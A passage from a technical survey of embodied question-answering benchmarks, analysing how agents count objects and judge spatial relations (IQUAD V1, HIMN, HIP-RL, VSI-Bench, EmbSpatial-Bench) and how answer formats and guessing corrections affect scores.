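The agent must also recognise when two views show the same object. If it sees a fork from the door and again from the sink, it has to decide whether it has seen one fork or two. Deng and colleagues give this as the reason a counting robot needs a memory. Finally, the agent has to keep a tally, possibly over hundreds of steps.

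When an agent has to count objects, errors in finding them compound. If a kitchen has three forks and the agent detects each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all three with a probability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Having three forks makes an existence question easier, because the agent only needs to find one. The table shows both effects for an agent that finds each fork with a probability of 0.9 and for one that also skips a fifth of the hiding places, and so finds each with a probability of 0.72.

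| Forks in the kitchen | Finds at least one (0.9) | Finds all (0.9) | Finds at least one (0.72) | Finds all (0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 92% | 52% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% | 98% | 37% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 59% | 99.8% | 19% |

The same agent, using the same vision and search abilities, can be nearly perfect on one question type and poor on the other. A low counting score doesn't show that the agent is bad at arithmetic.

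Double counting lowers the score further. Suppose the agent sees each fork it finds from two positions and correctly matches the two views 90% of the time. The probability of finding all three forks and counting each once is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. In another 4% of cases, the agent misses one fork and counts another twice, so its answer of three is correct by luck and still earns credit under exact-match scoring.

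A benchmark can detect correct counts reached by luck if it stores which objects make up the answer. *Have I Scene This Before?* (2026), a test of memory in wearable assistants, stores every qualifying object along with the number, so graders can check a correct count against the objects behind it. Designers of simulated scenes could do the same with little effort, since the simulator already has an identifier for each object.

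An agent can also guess the count from how a scene looks. In Deng's dataset, the four possible counts are about equally common overall, but the answer is mostly 0 or 1 for bins with 20 objects and 2 or 3 for bins with 50. An agent could therefore do better than chance by judging how full the bin is. To prevent this, a designer has to balance the answers within each level of clutter.

### Counts in one view and counts over a whole house

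Some counting questions need little of this. If all the stools stand at one kitchen counter, an agent that finds a good viewpoint can count them in a single image, without matching views or keeping a tally. Counting all the chairs in a house requires everything described above.

HM-EQA's existence and counting questions tend to be the easier kind. Ren and colleagues found that their exploration method brought the largest gains on these questions, and they attribute this to wording that often indicates where the agent should go, as in a question about stools at the kitchen counter. Their agent also cannot add up objects from several places, because the model receives one image at a time, so any correct count comes from a single view or a guess.

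*Embodied Referring Expression for Manipulation Question Answering in Interactive Environment* by Sima, Tan and Liu (2022) shows how much a question's scope matters. Each question is about the contents of one container, such as the cabinet above the coffee machine. The agent has to reach that container, distinguish it from similar ones, open it and answer. Their agent succeeded on 54.0% of existence questions and 55.9% of counting questions. Counting was no harder than existence here because both required only one look inside the right container.

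Most failures happened before the agent took that look. On counting questions, the agent reached the right place in 67.1% of cases and identified the container in 60.8%, so it gave the right number in about nine out of ten cases where it had got that far. The existence score of 54.0% is also better than it looks for a yes-or-no question. It evidently credits only episodes in which the earlier stages succeeded, since the weakest of the three agents scored 33.0%, far below chance.

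A benchmark that mixes the two kinds of counting question in one category should label each question with the number of views needed to see all the objects.

### The IQUAD V1 experiment

In IQUAD V1, the agent has to count objects throughout a kitchen, including those inside closed cupboards and drawers. Gordon and colleagues built an agent for this benchmark, the Hierarchical Interactive Memory Network (HIMN), with one component that makes decisions and several that carry them out.

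The planner chooses among 32 commands. It can send the agent to a position in a five-by-five grid in front of it, turn the camera, open or close something nearby, or call for an answer. A navigator then finds a route, a detector looks for objects in every new image, and an answering component produces the answer.

All of them share a spatial memory, a floor map with a record for each position. Each record holds the probability that each kind of object is there, whether the floor is free, whether the agent has inspected the spot, and whether it has tried to go there. The agent can write only to the part of the map near its current position, so new observations don't overwrite what it saw at the other end of the room. In principle, the map has enough information to justify answering "no", because it records where the agent has looked as well as what it has found.

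The planner learned by trial and error. It received rewards for correct answers and for covering more of the room, and penalties for wrong answers, each step taken, and attempting impossible actions.

Gordon and colleagues trained a simpler agent to compare with HIMN, a single network without a map. They call this baseline A3C after its learning algorithm, which HIMN's planner also uses. The baseline had perfect object detection because the simulator told it which objects were in view. They also had people answer a small sample of questions, and they tested HIMN with parts of its work done perfectly or with parts removed. The table gives accuracy in the five unseen kitchens, in per cent.

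| Agent | Existence | Counting | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| A3C baseline, perfect detection | 48.6 | 24.5 | 49.8 |
| HIMN | 68.5 | 30.4 | 58.7 |
| HIMN, perfect detection | 86.6 | 35.3 | 70.9 |
| HIMN, perfect detection and navigation | 88.6 | 48.4 | 72.5 |
| As above, planner not told the question | 50.0 | 24.5 | 50.3 |
| As above, no training signal about impossible actions | 49.8 | 24.8 | 50.0 |
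| People (small sample) | 90 | 80 | 90 |

The first row shows how well Gordon and colleagues balanced the answers. If the four possible counts are equally frequent, always giving the same count is correct only 25% of the time, so the counting questions are as balanced as the yes-or-no questions. The majority-answer baseline equals chance for all three question types.

The A3C baseline's accuracy stayed at chance even though it didn't have to recognise objects itself. Gordon and colleagues suspect that it lacked a lasting record of what it had seen and a clear signal for when to answer. HIMN's advantage therefore can't come from better object recognition, and its map is the most likely cause. But the two agents differ in so many ways that confirming this would require testing HIMN without the map.

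HIMN's counting score is only 5.4 points above chance. Treating the 640 counting questions as independent gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap is probably real, though five kitchens are a narrow sample. The agent had enough time, averaging 926 steps per counting question compared with 82 for people.

The human scores are a rough guide at best, because Gordon and colleagues don't give the sample size. All three scores are multiples of ten, so there could have been as few as ten questions per type. People scored lowest on counting, which is unsurprising because missing a single object can make a count wrong.

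### Where HIMN went wrong

Perfect detection raised HIMN's existence score by 18 points and its spatial score by 12, so most of its correctable errors on existence questions came from failing to recognise objects. With perfect detection and navigation, HIMN scored within two points of the human sample.

On counting questions, by contrast, perfect detection added only five points, and perfect navigation then added another 13. An agent stuck behind the table may still come across one fork, which is enough to answer "yes" to an existence question, but it won't find all of them. No run combined perfect navigation with ordinary detection, so the 13-point gain may depend on having good detection first.

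Even with both kinds of help, more than half of the counts were wrong. "Perfect navigation" only takes the agent by the shortest path to wherever the planner sends it. The planner still chooses where to look, what to open and when to stop.

A rough calculation suggests that missed objects do not fully explain the low counting score. If HIMN got every "no" question right, an existence score of 88.6% means that it found the object in 77% of the kitchens that had one. If it found each object at that rate, and answers from 0 to 3 were equally common, it would score about 71% on counting, well above its actual 48.4%. This estimate is too high, because finding any one of several objects is enough to answer an existence question. But the gap is large enough to suggest further errors in matching or in the tally. The map may also contribute, since it stores the probability of a fork at each position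 and not the number of forks, so two forks side by side could look like one.

One would separate these causes by giving the answering component a complete and correct map and measuring how well it counts. *Shifting the Baseline* points out that Gordon and colleagues did not measure the answering component independently of exploration. A designer who runs ablations on a counting test should include a run with a complete and correct map.

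The spatial score reached only 72.5% even with both aids. One known cause is that HIMN's map is flat, so the agent can't distinguish a cup inside a cabinet from one on top of it.

Without the question, HIMN's accuracy drops to chance, which Gordon and colleagues take as evidence that its planner uses the question to decide where to go and what to open. But the episode lengths suggest that the planner had also learned to give up early, since the average existence episode shrank from 619 steps to 151. The result shows only that this planner needed the question, because an agent that didn't know the question but opened every door and drawer could still answer all three types.

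In the last ablation, the planner was no longer told at each step which actions would fail. It was still penalised for trying impossible actions, but these rose from about 2% of its actions to more than half, and accuracy fell to chance. Detection and navigation were perfect throughout. A chance-level score can therefore come from a failure to learn basic movement, and does not show whether the agent can recognise or count objects.

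In the rearranged training kitchens, HIMN scored 73.7% on existence, 36.3% on counting and 60.7% on spatial relations, two to six points higher than in new kitchens. With perfect detection, the gaps on existence and counting grew to about seven points. Trouble recognising unfamiliar objects can't explain those gaps, so HIMN must have learned something about searching the training kitchens that did not carry over to the new ones.

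### Later scores on IQUAD V1

The 2019 agent by Gordon, Fox and Farhadi, called HIP-RL, added a symbolic planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions from a list of facts such as "cabinet 1 is closed". A learned controller decides when to call it and when to explore instead. The published scores combine the three question types:

| Agent | Accuracy | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| HIMN | 52.5% | 587 |
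| Symbolic planner alone | 56.9% | 139 |
| HIP-RL | 66.0% | 358 |
| HIMN, perfect detection | 64.3% | 532 |
| Symbolic planner alone, perfect detection | 74.5% | 170 |
| HIP-RL, perfect detection | 81.3% | 297 |
| HIMN, perfect detection and navigation | 69.9% | 655 |
| Symbolic planner alone, perfect detection and navigation | 68.1% | 57 |
| HIP-RL, perfect detection and navigation | 83.3% | 182 |

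Chance level for the mixture is 41.7%, and the human sample averages 86.7%. HIP-RL gained 13 points over HIMN with far fewer steps, mainly by searching systematically. Thorough search also helped during training, because an agent that looks only briefly can get a misleading training signal. If it misses a bowl in the last drawer and answers "no", it is penalized for an answer that fits everything it saw.

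The planner alone was fast but less accurate because it treats what it has seen so far as the whole room. It stops after checking every drawer it has seen, even if there are more behind it. Its "no" is therefore weak, as in the mug example. Perfect navigation lowered the score of the planner alone from 74.5% to 68.1%. Gordon, Fox and Farhadi explain that the ordinary navigator takes the agent to more varied positions, from which the detector sees more. A run with one perfect component is therefore not always an upper limit on an agent's score.

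HIP-RL also shows that detection and coverage are hard to separate. Each kitchen has its own design of cabinets and drawers, so the detector often failed to recognise them in new kitchens. The agent did not open the ones it had not recognised, so many places went unchecked. HIP-RL scored 77.8% in familiar kitchens and 66.0% in new ones. Perfect detection cut this 12-point gap to six. Part of the detection problem is therefore recognising the places where mugs and forks might be, although in an ablation table it all looks like a failure to recognise the mugs and forks themselves.

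The combined scores don't show how well HIP-RL counts. If, in the run with perfect detection and navigation, it had matched the human score of 90% on existence and spatial relations, it would have scored about 70% on counting. Gordon, Fox and Farhadi do report that the agent sometimes kept exploring after it could have answered, mostly on counting questions, because it was not sure it had checked everywhere.

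### Counting by recent vision-language models

Vision-language models have replaced the separate detectors and answering networks of 2018, but studies from 2025 found that they made mistakes even when all the objects were in one image. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, tested seven models and found that accuracy depended heavily on the number and type of objects, their arrangement and any distractors. They traced the errors to the last stage of the models, where internal representations become words. Retraining only that stage improved accuracy by up to 21%, which suggests that the representations contained information missing from the original answers. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that models had particular difficulty with images that mix several types of object. The answer format also matters.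 In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), counting accuracy recovered substantially when models could choose from a short list of numbers.

Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, isolated the problem of matching objects between views. They gave twelve models two photographs of the same real scene and asked how many different objects of a certain kind were visible in the two together. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of objects in the two photographs, the correct answer is

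|S₁ ∪ S₂| = |S₁| + |S₂| − |S₁ ∩ S₂|

where the last term is the number of objects that appear in both. In 200 questions, both photographs show the same objects. In 300, one photograph shows everything in the other and more. A model can answer all 500 by counting in each photograph and giving the larger number. In the remaining 200, each photograph shows at least one object that the other doesn't, so the larger number is always too small. If one photograph shows chairs A, B and C and the other shows B, C and D, the larger count is three, the sum is six and the correct answer is four.

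Accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 81.5% when both photographs showed the same objects, and from 4.5% to 50.0% when each showed objects missing from the other. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest in both cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 70.0% to 38.5%. Suhas and colleagues also had four models count the objects in each photograph separately. When each photograph showed objects missing from the other, the models' answer for the pair equalled the larger of their two separate counts in 34% to 62% of cases. If the separate counts are right, that answer is always too low.

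Part of the drop occurs because the answers are harder to guess, not only because the models have to match objects. Without any images, one of the models, Qwen3-VL, still got 37.5% of the questions with identical objects right, but only 7.0% of those where each photograph adds something. Fewer lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole drop, though, given how often the models answered with the larger count.

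More images did not reliably help. When Suhas and colleagues increased the number of photographs from two to six while keeping the same objects in view, all four models they tested did best with fewer than six. A robot walking through a house collects hundreds of images, many of the same chairs. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering mostly did worse. The proprietary models tested were older or smaller than their makers' best models by the end of 2026, so the scores are evidence of a common weakness, not of the limit of what models can do.

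Agents can avoid some of this by storing their observations outside the model. *EmbodiedBrain* has the model keep notes on its progress and on the evidence still missing, mark objects on a map and save selected images. Its agent scored 77.6% on HM-EQA using about a fifth of the allowed steps, compared with 58.4% and half the steps for the original agent by Ren and colleagues. Without the saved images, it scored 73.8%.

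These figures cover all five question types in HM-EQA, so they don't show whether counting has improved. An agent that answers 77.6% of the 500 questions correctly gets 112 wrong, so it could reach this score while missing all 80 counting questions.

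## Spatial-relation questions

Benchmarks use the label "spatial relation" for very different questions. An agent can answer "Is there lettuce in the fridge?" by looking into an open fridge. To answer "If I stand by the television and face the sofa, is the lamp on my left?", it has to work out where the lamp would be from a viewpoint it may never have had.

A single spatial score can hide large gaps between skills. *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) puts relative position, containment, support and occlusion in one category, on which the best model scored 80.7%. *Plan-Bench* (2026) scores spatial relations and occlusion order separately, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 75.0% on spatial relations but 22.0% on occlusion order.

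### Four kinds of relation

| Relation | Example | What the agent must represent | Views needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and support | Is there lettuce in the fridge? | both objects, their heights, and whether one encloses or carries the other | one good image, often after opening something |
| Adjacency | What is next to the sofa? | the sofa's neighbours, and how near counts as "next to" | one image, or several for a large object |
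| Relative distance | Is the lamp or the bookcase closer to the television? | the distances between objects, on one scale | one image if it shows everything, otherwise a map |
| Direction from a stated viewpoint | If I stand by the television and face the sofa, is the lamp on my left? | positions on a floor plan, and the direction the person faces | several views joined into a map |

The number of views an agent needs also depends on the size of the room. In a small room, a single image from the door may show the television, the lamp and the bookcase together, so the agent can compare the distances directly. In a large living room, the agent may see the lamp at the start of its tour and the bookcase a minute later, so it has to place both on a common map before it can compare the distances.

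Questions that require several images tend to be harder for current systems. Experts chose the image sets for *MMSI-Bench* (2025) so that its questions call for combining information from more than one image. *SpaceMCP* (2026), a system that gives a vision-language model access to 3D measuring tools, scored 49.2% on MMSI-Bench and 71.8% on VSI-Bench, a video benchmark with many questions about measurements.

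### Viewer-centred and scene-centred frames

A frame of reference is the set of directions that a speaker uses to describe a position. In a viewer-centred (egocentric) frame, the directions are the agent's left, right, front and back, and they change whenever it turns. In a scene-centred (allocentric) frame, the directions are fixed to the room, as on a floor plan, and stay the same when the agent moves or turns.

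Take a floor plan in metres, with x pointing east and y pointing north. The door is at (0, 0), the sofa at (0, 2), the television at (0, 5) and the lamp at (2, 4). Is the lamp on the left or the right? For a person standing at P and facing F, a program can work out the side on which an object Q lies from f = F − P and q = Q − P:

s = f_x q_y − f_y q_x

Q is on the left if s is positive and on the right if it is negative.

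- At the door, facing the television: f = (0, 5) and q = (2, 4), so s = 0 × 4 − 5 × 2 = −10. The lamp is on the right.
- By the television, facing the sofa: f = (0, −3) and q = (2, −1), so s = 0 × (−1) − (−3) × 2 = 6. The lamp is on the left.

In the scene-centred frame, the lamp stays two metres east of the line from the door to the television in both cases. Some people would use a third frame, the television's own left and right. A robot acts from its own position, so Du, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmbSpatial-Bench*, criticise earlier picture benchmarks for judging relations from the position of someone or something in the picture.

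When an agent can explore, the answer to "Is the lamp to the left of the television?" depends on where the agent is standing. EQA v1 and IQUAD V1 avoid this problem by using relations such as "in", "on" and "next to", which hold from any viewpoint. EmbSpatial-Bench fixes the viewpoint by giving the model one image. VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*, states the viewpoint in the question.

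When a question states a viewpoint, the model has to work out the room's layout from the camera's positions, then rotate that layout to match the view of someone standing elsewhere. Yang and colleagues describe one failure in which the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a window. Asked which way to turn after walking from the door to the bed, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "right", following the camera, though a person on that route would turn left.

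Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 poor answers from this model and attributed about 71% of the errors to relational reasoning or to converting between reference frames. They attributed the rest to recognition, language or logic. But they relied on explanations the model produced after answering, which may not match how it arrived at the answers.

### In, on and next to

The spatial questions in IQUAD V1 have the form "Is there lettuce in the fridge?" or "Is there a cup on the counter-top?" The agent has to go to the named place, open it if necessary, and look for the object. Since "in the fridge" mostly narrows the search, this is an existence question with a smaller search area, and the agent doesn't have to compare relations.

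The episode lengths mostly fit this reading. People averaged 43 steps on spatial questions and 58 on existence questions. Gordon and colleagues report that HIMN took 311 steps on spatial questions and 680 on existence questions when it had perfect object detection. With its ordinary detector, it took 516 steps on spatial questions and 318 on existence questions, so a narrower search only saved time if the agent could recognise what it was looking for.

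HIMN scored well above chance on these questions even though its flat map can't separate "in" from "on top of". For many of them, it must have been enough to know that the lettuce and the fridge were at the same spot on the floor, which doesn't require representing containment. HIMN's answering component also receives the current camera image and could use it to answer some of the remaining questions, so we can't conclude from the score that the map alone was enough.

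The question "Is the lettuce in the fridge?" tests whether an agent understands "in" only if some of the "no" cases depend on it. A flat map is sufficient when the lettuce is on the table or missing from the kitchen, but the agent has to represent height or enclosure when the lettuce is on top of the fridge. If half the answers are "no" and the lettuce is on top of the fridge in a fifth of those cases, an otherwise perfect agent with a flat map would lose only ten percentage points of accuracy. To test containment itself, a designer should pair each scene that has the object inside the container with one that has it on top of or right beside the container.

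Preposition questions, such as "What is next to the bathtub in the bathroom?", make up only 2.9% of EQA v1 because the answer filter removed so many predictable relations. The generator's "relate" operation returns pairs of objects where one is on, above, under, below or next to the other. Das and colleagues don't specify how close two objects must be to count as next to each other.

At a rate of 2.9%, about 15 of the first version's 529 test questions would be preposition questions. With 15 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a separate score for this type means very little. The filter also kept only questions about arrangements that vary between houses, so the remaining questions are not a fair sample of which objects stand next to each other in a home.

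### Relations from boxes and depths

EmbSpatial-Bench has 3,640 multiple-choice questions on single images from 277 scenes, some simulated and some scanned. Its six relations are above, below, left, right, close and far, all from the viewer's position. Du and colleagues computed them from the scene data instead of using an object detector, which could have introduced its own mistakes:

1. The program uses the camera's position to convert each object's 3D coordinates into a bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses the object in the image.
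2. It considers only pairs of objects whose boxes don't overlap.
3. If the whole box of A is to the left of the whole box of B, then A is left of B. The same rule covers right, above and below.
4. For close and far, it compares the average depth inside each box, where depth is the distance from the camera.
5. A filter removes boxes with a side shorter than 50 pixels or longer than half the image in that direction.

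People then checked that each object was identifiable, that the stated relation held and that the other options were wrong.

The rule for boxes is conservative and excludes many real spatial relations. A cup on a table usually overlaps the table in the image, and lettuce in a fridge overlaps the fridge, so the program produces no relation for either pair. Support and containment, the relations in IQUAD V1's questions, therefore hardly ever qualify.

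"Above" in an image can also differ from "above" in a room. If a camera is 1.5 metres high, looks straight ahead and has a focal length of 400 pixels, a point h metres high and d metres away appears 400 × (1.5 − h) / d pixels below the centre of the image. A stool 50 cm tall and 2 metres away extends from 200 to 300 pixels below the centre, and a laundry basket 60 cm tall and 4 metres away extends from 90 to 150. If the two are roughly in line, the basket's box is entirely above the stool's, and the program records the basket as above the stool. But both are on the floor, and most people would say the basket is behind the stool. The human check may have removed such cases, but a checker who judged positions in the picture would have accepted them.

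Average depth has a different problem, because a box also contains background. A thin floor lamp 2 metres from the camera might fill only a fifth of its box, with a wall 5 metres away filling the rest. The average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 metres. A bookcase 3 metres away that fills its whole box averages 3 metres, so this rule wrongly ranks it as closer than the lamp. A designer can avoid this by averaging only the object's pixels, if the scene data identify them.

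Du and colleagues tested twelve models in 2024. The best, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 49.1%, and GPT-4V scored 36.1%. People scored 90.3%, and guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Models have improved a great deal since then. Wizwand's *spatial understanding* page, which collects published results, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 81%.

Scores broken down by relation are more informative than the old totals. Du and colleagues published such a breakdown for MiniGPT-v2, a small open model, treating the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. On scans of real buildings from the Matterport3D collection, the model scored 91% on "above" and 77% on "below", but only about 31% on "left" and "right" and 26% to 30% on "close" and "far". Knowledge of ordinary rooms may explain part of this gap. Lamps tend to hang above tables, but a room's mirror image is just as plausible as the room itself,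 so "left" and "right" are hard to guess.

Du and colleagues then trained the model on 25,000 similar questions and on exercises in locating objects. On the same scans, scores on "left" and "right" questions rose to 82–84%, while scores on "close" reached 72% and "far" 60%. Du and colleagues attribute the lower depth scores partly to a lack of depth estimation in the models' training data. But the model also has to choose among four objects in the depth questions, whereas the others involve only two, so having to find more objects may explain part of the difference.

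### What VSI-Bench asks

VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real indoor scenes, including homes, offices and factories. The model receives a recorded tour, as in episodic-memory EQA. People wrote the route-planning questions, and a program generated the other seven question types from annotations of the scene scans.

| Question type | What the model has to give | Where the stored answer comes from |
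|---|---|---|
| Object count | the number of objects of one kind | the annotations; never one |
| Relative distance | which of four objects is closest to a given object | nearest points of the objects |
| Relative direction | where an object is for someone standing at a second object and facing a third | positions on the floor plan |
| Route plan | the missing turns in a route | a route that a person wrote |
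| Appearance order | the order in which four kinds of object first appear | the time at which enough of each object's pixels are visible |
| Object size | the longest side, in centimetres | the object's 3D bounding box |
| Room size | the floor area, in square metres | the outline of the scanned points |
| Absolute distance | the distance between two objects, in metres | nearest points of their 3D boxes |

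The first five question types concern layout or memory, and the last three are measurements. The measurements and the count have numerical answers, and a model earns partial credit on them for coming close.

Yang and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from VSI-Bench. For relative distance, they dropped a question if any two options' distances to the target were within 15 cm of each other, or within 30 cm in rooms larger than 40 square metres. Das and colleagues had required the two distances in their own distance questions to differ by at least two metres, so VSI-Bench tests much finer differences.

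The 3D boxes also make distance measurements inaccurate. The program measures absolute distance between points sampled inside the two objects' boxes. The box around an L-shaped sofa includes the empty corner, so the program measures a distance of almost zero to a coffee table in that corner, even if there is room to walk between the table and the sofa.

Direction questions have three levels of difficulty. The answer choices at the easy level are left and right. The medium level adds "back", which applies only if the person would have to turn at least 135 degrees to face the object. The hard level uses the four quadrants, such as front-left. An object 130 degrees to the left is "left" at the medium level and "back-left" at the hard level, though many people would say it is behind them. In the floor plan above, the lamp is 63 degrees to the left of someone who stands by the television and faces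 the sofa, so the correct answer is "left" at the easy and medium levels and "front-left" at the hard level.

*RevealBelief* (2026) notes that the published direction score is the average of the scores at the three levels. Guessing uniformly at random would give (50 + 33.3 + 25) / 3 ≈ 36%. Two models could have the same direction score even if one answers nearly every easy question correctly and the other is moderately good at all three levels.

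### Scores by question type

The table gives results in per cent. The people answered a sample of 50 questions per type, with no time limit, and could replay the videos. *SpatialDuet* (2026) reprints the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, and the other columns are from *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025).

| Question type | People | Always the most common answer | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
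|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 94.3 | 62.1 | 56.2 | 53.3 |
| Relative distance | 94.7 | 25.1 | 51.3 | 63.7 |
| Relative direction | 95.8 | 47.9 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Route plan | 95.8 | 28.4 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Appearance order | 100.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 | 68.9 |
| Object size | 60.4 | 29.9 | 64.1 | 73.3 |
| Room size | 45.9 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| Absolute distance | 47.0 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 34.5 |

GPT-5 averaged 55.0% over all eight question types, and people averaged 79.2%. The two were about even on the three measurement types, at 51.8% for GPT-5 and 51.1% for people, but on the other five GPT-5 averaged 57.0% and people 96.1%. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), which re-ran the benchmark with standard prompts, also found GPT-5 strong at basic geometric estimation but behind people at taking another perspective.

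GPT-5's 48.7% on direction questions is less than one point above the majority-answer baseline. On counting, GPT-5 scored nine points below the baseline, because more than half of the stored counts are "2", as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They also released a version of VSI-Bench with fewer questions answerable from text alone. This version omits 85.7% of the medium direction questions but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so direction scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

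Systems from 2026 have done much better on some question types. *SpaceMCP*, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 88.3% on absolute distance, nearly twice the human score, and 82.8% on relative direction. Its tools return distances and directions, so these scores mainly reflect how well the tools reconstruct the room. That is a fair thing to measure for a robot that would have such tools anyway. But the system scored only 46.2% on counting, while VST-7B, a small model without the tools, scored 82.1%.

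The lead on direction may also rest on only a few questions. The percentages fit a sample of 29 questions per type, since 82.8% is 24 out of 29 and the best rival's 69.0% is 20 out of 29. A small sample could also partly explain why *SpaceMCP* reports an average of 62.9% for SenseNova-SI, a family of models trained on spatial data, while the conference version of *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* reports 68.8%.

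### Testing the map directly

A model can answer a distance question wrongly because its map of the room is wrong or because it misreads a correct map. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro watch a video and then mark the centre of each object on a ten-by-ten grid. They counted the distance between two objects as correct if it was within one cell of the true distance. The distances were correct for 64% of the closest pairs, 12% of pairs about seven cells apart, and none of the pairs more than nine cells apart. The model's maps roughly captured which objects were near each other but did not give a consistent layout of the whole room.

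The model's accuracy on relative distance rose from 46% to 56% when it drew the grid before answering. It reached 66% when the model was given a correct 10 by 10 grid, and 78% with a correct 20 by 20 grid. In a room 6 metres across, each cell of the coarser grid is 60 cm wide, but the options in a question may differ by less than 20 cm. Even a correct map can therefore be too coarse to give the answer, and this caused some of the errors that remained with the 10 by 10 grid. A designer who supplies a correct map as an oracle condition should first check that it has enough detail to answer every question.

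A usable map should also let a model work out what would change if someone moved an object. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) tests this with questions about hypothetical changes to scenes in everyday photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 15 models tested, answered 34.6% correctly, compared with 87.9% for a human majority vote.

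## Answer formats and scoring

HIMN answered 58.7% of the spatial questions and 30.4% of the counting questions correctly in the unseen kitchens of IQUAD V1. Part of that gap comes from the answer format, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no spatial questions right but only a quarter of the counting questions, which have four possible answers. The format also determines how much an agent can learn from the question itself and whether a simple program can mark the answers.

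### Yes or no, fixed options and free text

Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers are easy to score because a program only has to compare the agent's choice with the stored one. Free-text answers are harder to score. In OpenEQA, for example, the stored answer to a question about where the speaker left a paper bag is "near two microwaves and a plastic drawer". An agent that answers "by the microwaves" is presumably right, but a person or another model has to score that answer.

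Fixed answer options give the agent more information. In HM-EQA, the question about the black suitcase comes with four options: the corner of the bedroom, the hallway, the storage room, and next to the television in the living room. The agent learns from these that the suitcase is in the house and that there are only four places to check. If the suitcase isn't in three of them, the agent can answer correctly without ever seeing it.

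Free-text answers remove these hints but don't prevent guessing. Many OpenEQA questions, such as whether the microwave door is propped open, have only two plausible answers. Majumdar and colleagues report that GPT-4, without seeing any images, scored 51.0% on questions about the state of objects and 15.4% on object recognition.

Ren and colleagues describe a compromise that HM-EQA itself doesn't use. The vision-language model writes its own options for the question, the program adds "An option not listed here", and the model picks one. Because the model writes the options, they give it no outside information, and the program can still read off a probability for each. But someone has to check whether the chosen text matches the stored answer, so scoring takes no less work than it does for free text.

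### Chance level and filler options

If question i has Kᵢ options, a uniform guess is correct with a probability of 1/Kᵢ. The chance level of a test with N questions is the average of these probabilities:

chance = (1/K₁ + 1/K₂ + … + 1/K_N) / N

Every HM-EQA question lists four options, but some of these are filler. Ren and colleagues needed four options for their method, so they padded shorter questions with entries such as "(Do not choose this option)". Guessing only among the real options would therefore score above 25% on average. For example, if half the questions had two real options and the other half had four, chance would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 37.5%.

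Ren and colleagues do not say how many questions they padded, but the question types allow an estimate. Existence and state questions together make up 41.8% of the set, and the published examples of both have only "yes" and "no" as real options. If all questions of these two types have two real options and all others have four, chance accuracy is 0.418 × 0.5 + 0.582 × 0.25 ≈ 35%. The true figure will differ somewhat, since a state question could have more options and a counting question fewer. Anyone with the released files can get the exact figure by counting the fillers.

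Comparing scores with chance also helps to spot those that are not on the same scale. Ren and colleagues' agent scored 58.4% on HM-EQA. When Cai and colleagues ran the same method with a different vision-language model, it scored 30.6%, below the estimated chance level. They mark answers with a judge model, as OpenEQA does, so the agent probably had to answer in its own words, though they do not say whether it saw the options. The different model may explain part of the drop, but putting both figures in one "HM-EQA" column would compare two different tests.

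### Correcting for guessing

Suppose an agent knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks uniformly among the options for the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

HIMN's corrected existence score is (68.5 − 50) / 50 ≈ 37%. The table shows the results that Gordon and colleagues published for the unseen kitchens. Each cell gives the raw accuracy, then the corrected accuracy, in per cent.

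| Agent | Existence | Spatial relation | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIMN | 68.5 → 37 | 58.7 → 17 | 30.4 → 7 |
| HIMN, perfect detection and navigation | 88.6 → 77 | 72.5 → 45 | 48.4 → 31 |
| People (small sample) | 90 → 80 | 90 → 80 | 80 → 73 |

The order of difficulty for HIMN stays the same after the correction, but the gaps between question types change a great deal. In the raw scores, existence questions are 10 points ahead of spatial ones, and counting is far behind both. After the correction, existence is 20 points ahead of spatial relations, and counting is only 10 points behind spatial relations. HIMN was close to guessing on both spatial relations and counting, though the raw scores alone would suggest a particular problem with counting.

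Correcting for guessing can also change the order of scores when they are closer together. An agent that scores 55% on yes-or-no questions and 45% on four-option questions looks better at yes-or-no questions, but its corrected scores are 10% and 27%. Corrected scores can also be negative. The A3C baseline's 48.6% on existence questions becomes about −3%, meaning it did no better than guessing. The correction also doubles the sampling error for yes-or-no questions.

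The assumption that an agent either knows the answer or guesses blindly is often wrong. Suppose the suitcase is equally likely to be in each of the four places and the agent has time to check two. It finds the suitcase half the time and otherwise guesses between the remaining two places, so its accuracy is 75%. The correction lowers this to 67%, which is still higher than the 50% of episodes in which the agent found the suitcase, because partial knowledge is counted as full knowledge of some of the questions.

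An agent that answers "no" whenever it hasn't found the object doesn't guess at random either. The searcher from the mug example finds 72% of the mugs and scores 86% on a balanced test, where half the answers are "no". The correction turns this back into exactly 72%, because always answering "no" on such a test is right as often as a coin toss. On an unbalanced test the correction fails, and it is better to subtract the majority-answer baseline than chance.

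### Marking free text with LLM-Match

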